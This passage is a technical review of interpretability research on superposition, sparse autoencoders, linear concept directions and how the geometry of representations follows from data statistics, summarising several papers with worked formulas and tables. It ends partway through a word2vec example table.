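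*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) showed that computing features takes many more neurons than storing them. If only a few features are active at once, a layer can store q on-off features with about log q neurons. But to compute q new features, each active when both inputs in a specified pair are active, a network needs at least about √(q log q) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features.

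The argument counts possible tasks, because an architecture that can compute any list of q such features must have different weights for each list. A million different features can be listed in so many orders that specifying one order takes about 18.5 million bits. A square weight matrix with one bit per weight would need a width of about 4,300 to store them. Adler and Shavit also constructed an error-free network that comes close to the limit, with about √q · log q neurons and a fixed number of layers. The network's output is also in superposition, so further layers can continue the computation.

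The limit applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every list, not to any single function. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and others for one fixed task, computing all pairs of d inputs at once. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are active. The network reads each pair by averaging the neurons connected to both inputs in the pair. If the inputs are in superposition, the width needed grows roughly as √d, although there are about d²/2 outputs. The construction isn't practical at realistic sizes because the formula for the width also contains large logarithmic factors.

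Neither construction shows that training finds such solutions, and the evidence from small networks is mixed. In 2025, Braun and others trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The network had a lower loss than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which seemed to show that it was computing in superposition. Bhagat and others then found that the network's fixed random embedding added a linear mixture of the features to the task. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

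Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the experiment without the mixture and varied the loss function. With squared error, which is enough to make the toy model store features in superposition, the network computed only half of the features. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, it computed all 100 approximately, using five to seven neurons for each feature and sharing each neuron among ten to twelve features. This is probably because a higher power penalizes large errors more heavily, so leaving out a feature adds more to the loss than computing every feature with a small error.

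## Do large language models store features as the toy model predicts?

Language models match the toy model of superposition best in their output layer, where they fit tens of thousands of tokens into a few thousand dimensions. The evidence that their hidden layers store concepts in the same way is weaker than it looks. The toy model's regular shapes depend on features occurring independently, but features in real text tend to occur together or exclude each other.

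### Loss and width

The toy model predicts that the loss from interference falls as 1/m when a layer of width m stores many more features than it has dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested how far this scaling depends on the data. They trained toy networks with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, and controlled the degree of superposition through the optimizer. One setting pulled every feature vector towards length 1, which produced strong superposition. Another applied ordinary weight decay, under which the layer stored only about m features.

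Under strong superposition, the loss fell as a power of the width, with exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three distributions of feature frequencies. Under weak superposition, the network stores only the most common features, so its loss depends on how common the others are. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the exponent should be α − 1.

The two regimes make very different predictions for language, because token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1. With α = 1 and 50,000 tokens, widening a layer from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would reduce the loss by about 18% under weak superposition and by half under strong superposition.

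Liu and colleagues examined the output heads of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights, to see which regime language models are in. The output head is a model's last matrix. It has one row per token in the vocabulary, and the model scores a token by the inner product of its row with the final hidden vector. The researchers treated each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction. No row had shrunk to zero, so the models represent every token. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were too noisy for the researchers to fit a line.

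They also measured each model's loss L on four text collections and fitted the formula

L = C/mᵃ + L₀

The fit uses the same C and a for all models, but a separate L₀ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. L₀ covers the loss that widening a model cannot remove, such as loss from the unpredictability of language itself. The best-fitting exponent was a = 0.91 ± 0.04. Liu and colleagues inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results on another family, the Chinchilla models.

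These exponents fit strong superposition much better than weak superposition, but the measurements could have other explanations. Developers choose a vocabulary larger than the width, so the rows have to overlap unless the model leaves some tokens unrepresented. The model represents every token, which is more informative than the overlap itself. Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so the overlaps don't show that training arranged the rows any better than chance would.

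It is also unclear why language models are in this regime. The toy networks reached it because their training artificially pushed rows towards length 1, but language models reach it in ordinary training. Liu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes any probability given to wrong tokens. A row of zeros always produces a score of zero, but a row that points away from the hidden vector produces a negative score and so a lower probability. A nonzero row can therefore reduce the loss even for a rare token.

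### Other explanations of the same exponent

In these model families, wider models are also deeper. The number of weights grows roughly as m^2.5, whereas at constant depth it would grow as m². Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss must come from processing in the layers, and they expect this part to fall at a similar rate because developers roughly balance width against depth. The fitted exponent may therefore describe a mixture of this loss and the loss from limited width.

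Several other theories also predict power laws. Some treat training as fitting a smooth function, and others treat it as learning separate skills in order of frequency. The exponents in these theories depend on the data, so the theories could accommodate an exponent of 0.91 but don't specifically predict it.

Averaging is a more serious rival explanation because it predicts the same exponent. If m parts of a network do the same job with independent errors, the squared error of their average is proportional to 1/m, even if no features overlap. The standard correction to the infinite-width theory is also proportional to 1/m. Liu and colleagues argue that averaging matters mainly in networks with more capacity than their task requires, and that language models have less than theirs requires. This is plausible, but measuring the exponent can't confirm it.

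Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes with width and feature statistics. Training models that differ only in width would rule out depth as an explanation, but averaging would still predict that loss falls as 1/m. Changing the statistics of the text would be more informative. In the toy model, the exponent is roughly the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), so it should stay near 1 until α reaches 1.5 and then rise, reaching 2 at α = 2. Averaging gives no reason to expect this pattern. Researchers could also change the degree of superposition at a fixed width, for example through the weight decay on the output head. In the toy model, networks with stronger superposition had a lower loss than others of the same width.

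In the toy model, the loss falls as 1/m only above the critical width that Guo and colleagues found. The output head seems to meet this condition, since every token has a direction. The condition is hard to check for hidden layers because researchers don't have a list of their features.

### Counting features in hidden layers

Researchers usually look for these features with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each hidden vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If a layer stores features in superposition, the dictionary directions should match the feature directions.

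Dictionaries for language models now contain up to millions of directions, many of which seem to have a clear meaning. But researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so finding more directions than dimensions is not evidence of superposition. The evidence has to come from tests of the directions, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual tests are weak.

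They first generated artificial hidden vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. When some features were much more common than others, the same three designs explained 71% and found 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of which belonged to the most common features.

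This test is hard because 100 dimensions is close to the toy model's critical width. The formula for that width, E log(n/E), gives about 102 dimensions for 20 active features out of 3,200. The task was still possible, since the fourth design found 99.9% of the directions when all features were equally common, but it found only 43% when some features were more common than others.

The true directions in real language models are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with restricted ones. In the restricted ones, each direction started at random and had to stay within 37 degrees of its starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The table shows results for one design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with a width of 2,304. The dictionary had 73,728 directions, with about 160 active at a time.

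| Test | Fully trained | Held near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting from a written description whether a text activates a direction (chance is 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept, such as sentiment, from one direction (chance is 0.5) | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Success at changing one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

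Directions near a random starting point can still be meaningful. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any feature, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers that 0.6 to about 0.31, the score for changing facts fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and concept detection from 0.66 to 0.64. With fixed random directions, concept detection was 0.69, but the share of variance explained fell to 0.57 and the score for changing facts to 0.55. Learning the directions therefore helps, though some of the tests are barely sensitive to it.

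Sparse autoencoders may themselves train lazily. After 5% of training, one autoencoder explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to where they had started. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that autoencoders work in large part by selecting suitable combinations of nearly random directions.

They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. The results don't rule out superposition in hidden layers. But high scores on these tests are poor evidence for it, especially since autoencoders also find interpretable-looking directions in language models with random weights.

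### Correlated features

The triangles, pentagons and opposite pairs of the toy model appear when features are independent, but features in text can be correlated. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often occur together. Elhage and colleagues also tested small groups of correlated features. Their networks kept these features perpendicular if there were enough dimensions, placed them close together if there weren't, and merged them into one direction when dimensions were very scarce.

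In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on data from real text. Each input listed which of 10,000 common words occurred in a Wikipedia passage, and the network had to reproduce the list from a much smaller hidden vector. The features were known, as in the toy model, but they were correlated rather than independent.

Interference can be useful when features are correlated. Suppose two features always occur together and the network stores both in one dimension, each with weight 1/√2. When both have the value 1, the hidden number is √2 and each output is 1, half from the feature itself and half from interference. If the features were independent, each output would only be the average of the two values.

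Sharing also works with smaller weights. The two squared weights in the example add up to 1, whereas those of an opposite pair add up to 2. In general, if correlations confine the data to m dimensions, a network can reproduce any number of features with squared weights that add up to m. Filtering out interference with a ReLU takes a total squared weight of about 1 per feature. Weight decay penalizes squared weights, so it favours sharing, as does a narrow layer.

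This matches what the networks learned. At a width of 200, words with related meanings formed clusters, such as sports terms or proper names. The clusters were weaker at a width of 800 but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. By contrast, weight decay made the network drop features in Liu and colleagues' experiments with independent features. The evidence for the clusters comes mostly from looking at two-dimensional maps of the word directions.

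The word "Beatles" shows the mechanism more directly. The network hardly reproduced it when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, related words such as the band members' surnames raised the output for "Beatles", and the network reproduced the word better in 81% of the passages that contained it than when it stood alone. A negative bias and the ReLU kept the network from outputting "Beatles" when the related words appeared without it.

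Real data can produce both kinds of superposition in one network. In a network of width 800, a linear readout could recover the 522 most common words reasonably well, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout. An artificial dataset with 12 features, each correlated with its neighbours in a ring, switched between the two kinds as the width increased. Below a width of six, the feature directions followed the correlations, and from six to ten they formed opposite pairs. Six is also the smallest width at which 12 directions fit without any positive overlaps.

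The feature arrangements reported in real language models look more like those in these networks than those in the original toy model. Prieto and colleagues cite studies that found clusters of related features and circles for concepts such as the months. Other work has found that categories form polytopes, but not the regular ones of the toy model. Shi and colleagues add that some concepts take up several dimensions or lie along curved surfaces. Much of this evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, so it shares their weaknesses. The resemblance also doesn't prove that correlations cause these arrangements. Proving that would require changing the correlations in a language model's training text.

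Some geometry comes from the task rather than from correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no cities were correlated, but the network still arranged them as a map because the task required their coordinates.

### The dispute over computation in superposition

Much of the evidence that training can produce computation in superposition comes from a small network that Braun and others trained to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), they called what the network does "compressed computation" because they suspected that, unlike superposition, it might not depend much on sparsity. *Compressed Computation* (2025) argues that the two are hard to tell apart in toy models whose hidden layer is smaller than their input.

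The mixture of features that gave the network its advantage was a side effect of its design. Each input had a fixed random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a skip connection carried the inputs past the neurons to the output. Braun and others chose this large space because in it the network did better than one that computes only half of the ReLUs. But random directions in 1,000 dimensions still overlap by about 0.03, so a little of every input leaked into every output. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the neurons therefore had to fit

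y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed. A network trained with M lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without M. With random matrices in place of M, the loss improved as their entries grew to about 0.03, roughly the size that the original design produces.

This is strong evidence that M gave the original network its advantage. However, Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain how the network used M, and Shi and colleagues note that the loss curves come from single training runs.

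Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the skip connection, and with it M. Their network still ignored half of the features when trained on squared error, but not when trained on the fourth power of the error. Neurons that serve several features leak small errors into many outputs, and the fourth power makes these errors count for much less, which may explain the difference. Ninety-nine errors of 0.1 add up to 0.99 when squared, about as much as one missed output of 1, but only to 0.0099 when raised to the fourth power.

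Every exponent tried from 2.5 to 8 had the same effect as the fourth power. Under the fourth-power loss, the solution that ignores half the features did about 28 times worse than the trained network.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested whether each feature's small set of shared neurons identifies it. When they moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. When they replaced the learned sets with artificial ones of the same kind and adjusted three numbers, the loss was only about 12% higher. The general pattern therefore matters much more to the loss than which neurons each feature uses.

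This network probably computes in superposition, but that shows only that training can find such a solution under a suitable loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave deeper networks and more realistic computations to future work. In a language model, researchers would have to show that later layers use a computed feature, for example by changing it and measuring the effect on the output. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that some one-layer networks with random weights already make every "both of these are active" feature readable, so finding that a linear probe can read the feature would not be enough.

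### Which assumptions fail

Language models store features in the output head as the toy model predicts. Features outnumber dimensions, their overlaps are about 1/m, and the loss falls at close to the predicted rate. The agreement holds even though language models don't use the toy model's squared error. But the toy model assumes that only width limits performance. This is false for real models, which also vary in depth, so the measured exponent is hard to interpret.

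Researchers can't yet test the toy model's predictions about capacity in hidden layers, because the model starts from a known list of features and they don't have one for those layers. The regular shapes don't carry over because features in text are correlated. The rule that sparse features share space under squared error assumes that the network only has to reproduce its input, and it also failed in the small network that had to compute ReLUs.

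## When do concepts become linear directions?

A concept is a linear direction if changing it moves a network's representation the same way in every context. By the end of training, a solvable linear network represents concepts perfectly linearly if either the inputs or the targets encode them separately, and partly linearly if both mix them. Experiments on larger networks match the theory's trends, but nobody has yet tested its exact numerical predictions on those networks.

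### What probes and steering assume

The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks encode many high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, define this precisely for concepts with two values. Such a concept is linear if, for every pair of words or sentences that differ only in that concept, the difference between their vectors points in the same direction, though its length may vary.

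The abstraction score is the cosine similarity between the differences in two contexts, and it equals 1 exactly when this condition holds. A score of −1 is the worst case, because the direction that means "female" in one context then means "male" in the other.

Linear probes depend on this score when researchers use them in new contexts. Suppose a probe learns to tell squares from circles using only red objects, and researchers then apply it to blue ones. If the blue squares and circles are a distance D apart, the representations within each class vary by σ along the probe's direction, and the threshold lies midway between the two blue classes, the error rate is approximately

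Φ(−αD/2σ)

where α is the abstraction score and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below z. With D = 4σ, the probe makes 2.3% errors at a score of 1, 16% at 0.5 and 50% at 0, which is no better than guessing.

A probe can work perfectly in the contexts it was trained on even when the score is 0. Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, illustrate this with digits that are odd or even and small or large. Suppose the four groups have these representations:

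| | Odd | Even |
|---|---|---|
| Small | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Large | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The probe (1, −1, 1, −1) separates odd from even without error. But the difference between odd and even is (1, −1, 0, 0) for small digits and (0, 0, 1, −1) for large ones. These two directions are perpendicular, so a probe trained only on small digits gives the same output for every large digit.

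Steering (adding a concept's direction to a hidden vector to change the output) also requires the network to use that direction. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for categories such as "part of France". They then subtracted the France direction from the representation of "Paris", added the one for Germany, and checked whether Germany became more likely in the model's output.

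In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the correct category for 75% of test items, averaged over five domains such as places and people. Steering succeeded in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions. In Qwen3 14B, the directions for organisms identified the correct category 80% of the time, but steering worked in only 12% of cases. The abstraction score measures only geometry, so a theory of it can help predict how well a probe transfers but not whether steering will work.

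### Why training might make concepts linear

Jiang and colleagues explain linearity by the way language models turn scores into probabilities. Let f(x) be the final hidden vector for a context x and g(y) the output head's vector for a token y, so that the token's score is f(x) · g(y). For two tokens y₁ and y₀ that differ only in one concept, the model's probabilities satisfy

log(p(y₁|x) / p(y₀|x)) = f(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

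If the concept is independent of all others, then in any context that leaves the concept open, the left side is the same for every such pair of tokens. The differences g(y₁) − g(y₀) therefore all have the same inner product with each of these context vectors, so they agree in every direction that the vectors span. Earlier explanations of word analogies used similar reasoning about word statistics.

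Other contexts determine the concept's value, so one of the two tokens should have a probability of zero. The model can only approach zero by continually lengthening the difference between the token vectors. For a simplified part of the training problem, Jiang and colleagues proved that gradient descent lengthens all the differences along the same direction, so their cosine similarity converges to 1.

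This convergence can be slow. In the simplest version, the loss is e^(−L), where L is the length that the differences have gained along the shared direction, and gradient flow gives L = ln(1 + t). Suppose two differences each keep a part of length 1 from their random initial values, and these parts are perpendicular to the shared direction and to each other. Then the cosine similarity of the two differences is L²/(L² + 1), which is 0.85 at t = 10, 0.96 at t = 100 and 0.99 at t = 10,000.

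In simulations with three to seven concepts, Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of at least 0.97 between differences for the same concept. The similarities were lower in the language model LLaMA-2, but differences for the same concept were still more alike than differences for separate concepts, which were almost perpendicular. Jiang and colleagues suggest that natural language is more complicated than their model and that some concepts may take up more than one dimension.

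Wang and colleagues also predict a score of 1, but for networks that output the concepts themselves, such as whether a digit is odd and whether it is large. They prove that if all combinations of concepts are equally common and weight decay acts on both layers, the hidden layer has this score at every global minimum of the loss, even in a ReLU network of finite width. Their proof doesn't show how the score changes during training or whether training reaches a global minimum.

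### Two concepts in a linear network

A linear network with two binary concepts is simple enough to solve for the whole of training. Let the shape s and the colour c each be 1 or −1. The average representation of each combination can be written as

r(s, c) = r₀ + s r_S + c r_C + sc r_SC

The difference between the two shapes is then 2(r_S + c r_SC). The vector r_S is the signal mode, the part of the shape direction that is the same for both colours. The vector r_SC is the interaction mode, which changes sign with the colour. If the two are perpendicular, the abstraction score for shape is

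α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν),  ν = |r_SC|²/|r_S|²

where ν is the noise ratio. In the example with digits, both modes have the same length, so ν = 1 and the score is 0.

The inputs have noise ratio νₓ and the targets have noise ratio ν_y. If the targets are only labels for shape and colour, ν_y is zero. It may not be zero for next-token prediction, because nobody designs those targets to keep concepts separate.

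The solution relies on two assumptions. The inputs, targets and initial representations must share the same modes, and the readout (the output layer) must always be the best one for the current representation, given a penalty on large readout weights. Each mode then develops independently. If x and y are a mode's strengths in the inputs and targets, its strength a in the hidden representation follows, in suitable units,

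da/dt = 2xy · a/(1 + a)²

While a is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2xy, much like a mode in a deep linear network. Once a is large, da/dt is about 2xy/a, so a grows only as 2√(xyt). It never stops growing, because a stronger representation lets the readout weights shrink, which lowers the penalty.

At late times, each mode's strength is therefore proportional to the square root of xy. The noise ratio of the hidden representation approaches q = √(νₓν_y), and the final abstraction score is

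α = (1 − q)/(1 + q)

For example, noise ratios of 0.25 for the inputs and 0.04 for the targets correspond to scores of 0.60 and 0.92. These ratios give q = 0.1 and a final score of 0.82. If either ratio is zero, the final score is 1, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' result for targets that are the concepts themselves.

### Small initial weights can hide the final score

The size of the initial weights affects how the score changes during training, but not its final value. In the example, if the signal mode has strength 1 in both the inputs and targets, it initially grows at rate 2, while the interaction mode grows at 0.02. If both start very small, the signal mode becomes strong long before the interaction mode is noticeable, so the score rises almost to 1 and falls only when the interaction mode catches up.

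The table gives the exact solution for this example. Random initial weights approximately preserve the inputs' noise ratio, so the score starts at 0.60 in every row.

| Initial strength of the signal mode | Highest score | Period with a score above 0.95 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | none | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.93 | none | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | t = 1.2 to 425 | 0.82 |
| 0.000001 | above 0.9999 | t = 1.2 to 1,000 | 0.82 |

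In the third row, the signal mode reaches a strength of 1 at t = 3.5 and the interaction mode at t = 424. The score then declines slowly and is still 0.84 at t = 10,000. Anyone who stopped training at t = 100 would measure a nearly perfect score and might reasonably assume it was permanent. In general, the time the score stays near 1 grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the initial strength, so it becomes arbitrarily long as the initial weights shrink.

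The assumption about the readout is least accurate early in training, when the score rises. In a simulation that trained the readout by ordinary gradient descent, the score at first differed from the solvable model's but later came close to it.

### Depth moves the score towards the targets

In a deep linear network, the noise ratio changes from layer to layer by a constant factor. If the network has L hidden layers and they all contribute equally to each mode, the final noise ratio of layer ℓ is

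νₓ^(1 − ℓ/(L+1)) · ν_y^(ℓ/(L+1))

With one hidden layer, this is the earlier square root. With four hidden layers, the same inputs and targets give final scores of 0.70, 0.79, 0.85 and 0.89 in successive layers. The last layer's score is higher than the 0.82 of the network with one hidden layer, and would approach the targets' score of 0.92 as the network got deeper. In the colour probe example, going from 0.82 to 0.89 would reduce the error rate from about 5.1% to 3.7%.

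Depth helps only if the targets have a higher score than the inputs. If the targets mix the concepts more than the inputs do, adding layers makes the concepts less linear.

### What a ReLU changes

A ReLU affects the score in two ways. It changes what the network learns, and it changes the geometry of whatever passes through it.

The first effect makes the inputs matter more and the targets less. A ReLU unit receives a gradient only from inputs that switch it on, and whether it is on can depend on both shape and colour. The updates therefore contain an interaction between shape and colour even if the targets don't. Theorists have solved this case for very wide networks with one hidden layer, assuming that shape and colour are equally strong and that the inputs to the hidden units have a Gaussian distribution across units.

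When the targets contain no interaction, a linear network always reaches a score of 1. In a ReLU network, the score measured just before the ReLU reaches 1 only if νₓ is at most 1. The score ends at 0 when νₓ is about 3.5 and approaches −1 as νₓ grows further. Networks with S-shaped units behave much more like linear networks than ReLU networks do. The threshold at νₓ = 1 fits Wang and colleagues' theorem, which covers inputs ranging from mutually perpendicular (νₓ = 1) to fully aligned with the labels (νₓ = 0).

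The second effect is an attenuation law. Under the same Gaussian assumption, the nonlinearity multiplies the score by a factor between 0 and 1. The proof covers ReLUs, leaky ReLUs (which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero) and one kind of S-shaped unit.

A ReLU can lower the score substantially. Suppose each hidden unit receives the input sA + cB, where s = ±1 is the shape, c = ±1 is the colour, and A and B are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance ½ that differ from unit to unit. Before the ReLU, the score is 1, because changing the shape changes the input by 2A for either colour. After the ReLU, the average product of the shape differences for the two colours is 1/π and the average square of each is 1 − 1/π, so the score is 0.318/0.682, or 0.47.

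This result depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. If half of the units instead respond only to shape and the other half only to colour, the representation kernel before the ReLU can be exactly the same as in the previous example, but the ReLU leaves the score at 1 because no unit mixes the concepts. The attenuation law therefore doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, whose score of 1 applies to activations after the ReLU. Trained networks may not meet the Gaussian assumption, since Vyas and colleagues found that activations in their image networks became clearly non-Gaussian during training.

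### Tests in image networks

The paper that derived these laws tested them on 3dshapes, a dataset of computer-generated pictures of simple objects. The test images showed red and blue cubes and spheres, with varying sizes, orientations and backgrounds. The networks were small ResNets with ReLUs, which broke several of the theory's assumptions. Each result was an average over 20 training runs.

Three predictions held. The highest score during training was lower when the initial weights were larger. The final score in the last layer rose as the number of residual blocks increased from two to eight, and within the eight-block networks it rose from layer to layer. The researchers report agreement only in the direction of each effect, not in its size. They chose the targets' noise ratio themselves, so they might have been able to make a numerical prediction if they had estimated the inputs' ratio.

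To test the attenuation law in large pretrained models, researchers removed one nonlinearity at a time. They replaced a single block's GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, with a function that returns its input unchanged, then measured the score in that block's output. In DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, this raised or preserved the shape score in all 24 layers. The unmodified model's shape score also increased with depth.

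This is only indirect support for the prediction that nonlinearities weaken linear structure. The proof doesn't cover the GELU, and it compares activations immediately before and after a nonlinearity, whereas the experiment measured the output of a whole block, which also contains everything earlier blocks passed on.

### Tests in a language model

The test on Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model, used 18 bilingual concepts such as English–Spanish, each with 80 word pairs like "man" and "hombre". Each word pair gives a difference vector, and a concept's score is the average cosine similarity between two of these vectors, taken over all 3,160 combinations. Removing the nonlinearity in the last block raised the score for all 18 concepts, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average.

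The researchers also trained a probe for each concept on 40 word pairs and tested it on the other 40. Removing the nonlinearity improved or preserved accuracy for 17 concepts and raised the average from 94.4% to 95.3%. Each test contained 80 words, so the average gain was less than one word per concept. Accuracy fell only for French–Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%, a difference of one word. All the concepts also used the same split into training and test pairs. The consistent rise in the score is much better evidence for the law than the change in accuracy.

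Probes are 94% accurate even though the score is only about 0.2, probably because the score compares individual word pairs, each with its own peculiarities, whereas a probe combines many pairs. If every difference has the same length and consists of a shared part and an unrelated part, an average similarity of 0.207 implies that the mean of 40 differences has a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the shared direction.

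The solvable model compares the mean representations of whole classes, so a score of 0.207 between single word pairs can't be compared directly with a predicted final score such as 0.82. To test the formula in a language model, researchers would have to average over many examples in each context and estimate the noise ratios of both the inputs and the next-token targets.

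## Can the geometry of representations be computed from the statistics of the data?

Researchers can calculate the representation kernel at the end of training from the labels for classifiers, and from word counts for simple word-vector models. Formulas based on word counts also predict how language models with about two billion weights arrange months, places and categories. But these formulas give each word a single vector, so they can't explain how a word's representation changes with context.

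### Class labels and neural collapse

If an image classifier keeps training after it has fitted every label, its last hidden layer tends to give all images of a class nearly the same vector. The class averages, measured from their common centre, tend towards equal lengths and equal angles between them, so three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. With C classes, the cosine between any two averages approaches −1/(C − 1). Papyan, Han and Donoho described this pattern, known as neural collapse, in 2020.

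Theorists explain it with a free-representation model, usually called an unconstrained features model. They assume that the network is flexible enough to give any input any last hidden vector. The earlier layers then drop out of the problem, and the hidden vectors themselves become the variables that training adjusts. Let H hold these vectors, one column per example, W the output weights, and Y the correct outputs with their average subtracted. With squared error and weight decay λ, training minimizes

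½|WH − Y|² + (λ/2)(|W|² + |H|²)

where |·|² is the sum of the squared entries. This problem splits into the modes of Y. The cheapest way to produce a mode of strength a is to give W and H the strength √a each, which costs λa. Minimizing ½(s − a)² + λa for a mode of strength s gives a = s − λ, or zero if s is smaller than λ.

If all classes are equally common, their C − 1 modes are equally strong, so the kernel HᵀH is proportional to the matrix of inner products between the centred labels. This inner product is 1 − 1/C for two examples of the same class and −1/C for two of different classes, which gives the regular arrangement above.

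This calculation doesn't use the images, so it places cats as far from dogs as from trucks. Shuffled labels should also produce the same geometry as true ones. This fits Nam and colleagues' finding that the last layer reorganized about as thoroughly in both cases.

When some classes have more examples than others, the modes differ in strength. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, consider a dataset in which half of the classes have R times as many examples as the other half. The modes that separate the common classes from each other have strength √R, the mode that separates common from rare classes has strength √((R + 1)/2), and the modes that separate the rare classes from each other have strength 1. They trained a small convolutional network on two digits with 100 examples each and two with 10 each, for which the strengths are 3.2, 2.3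 and 1. The network learned these distinctions in order of strength. It could tell the common digits apart by step 13, and at step 55 it confused only the two rare digits with each other.

### From labels to next tokens

A language model is also a classifier, but the same context can have several correct next tokens. Zhao and Thrampoulidis describe the training text by a table with a row for each token and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows the context and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average from its entries. In the free-representation model with very weak weight decay, the singular vectors of this table approximately determine the directions of both the token vectors and the context vectors. Theorists have proved this approximation only for symmetric cases, and the evidence for other cases is experimental. The approximation implies that the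 final directions depend on whether a token ever follows a context, not on how often it does.

The main example uses sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The strongest mode separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. With squared error, the free-representation model trains like a deep linear network, so the time it takes to learn each mode should be inversely proportional to the mode's strength.

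To test this order, Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a two-layer transformer of width 128 on such sentences. By epoch 20 it distinguished broad groups such as plants and animals. It learned finer groups, such as organisms that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200. This supports the predicted order. They didn't compare the predicted times with the measured ones, and they derived those predictions for squared error, not for the cross-entropy loss that language models use.

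In more natural text, with 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts, individual modes mostly had no clear meaning. But words with the same signs on the five to seven strongest modes often formed meaningful groups, such as past-tense verbs, proper names or months. This is fairly weak evidence, because seven modes allow 128 combinations of signs and the researchers judged the groups by looking at word lists.

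The theory also assumes that the hidden layer has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, but language models have far fewer dimensions than tokens. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suspect that these models keep only the strongest modes, and a small artificial experiment supports this.

Long contexts are a more serious problem because most of them occur only once, and so have only one next token in the training text. *Beyond Co-occurence* points out that neural collapse would then place representations equally far apart, yet language models learn that "red" is more like "blue" than like "circle". Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue that shorter contexts, which have more possible continuations, provide the missing structure. But if no two contexts share a next token, the similarity presumably has to come from the inputs, through the layers that the free-representation model leaves out.

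### Word vectors from a table of counts

Word2vec, the early method for learning word vectors, avoids this problem because it ignores longer contexts. It raises the inner product of the vectors for words that occur near each other and lowers it for random pairs. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) solves a close approximation of word2vec.

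Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the words' overall frequencies. If x is the inner product of their vectors, the loss for this pair is, for small x and up to a constant,

Pᵢⱼ(x²/4 − x) + PᵢPⱼ(x²/4 + x)

Completing the square shows that the loss is lowest when x equals

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

In the normalized co-occurrence matrix, the entry for two words is 0 if they occur together as often as they would by chance, 2/3 if they occur together twice that often, and −2 if they never occur together.

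Word2vec gives all word pairs roughly equal weight by skipping many occurrences of frequent words. If the weights are exactly equal, training minimizes |WWᵀ − M|², where W has one row per word. With d dimensions, the best solution uses the d eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. A word's coordinate along each eigenvector is its entry in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue.

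The table shows invented values of M for four words and the vectors that follow from them.

| | king | queen | man | woman | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.7 | (0.71, 0.45) |
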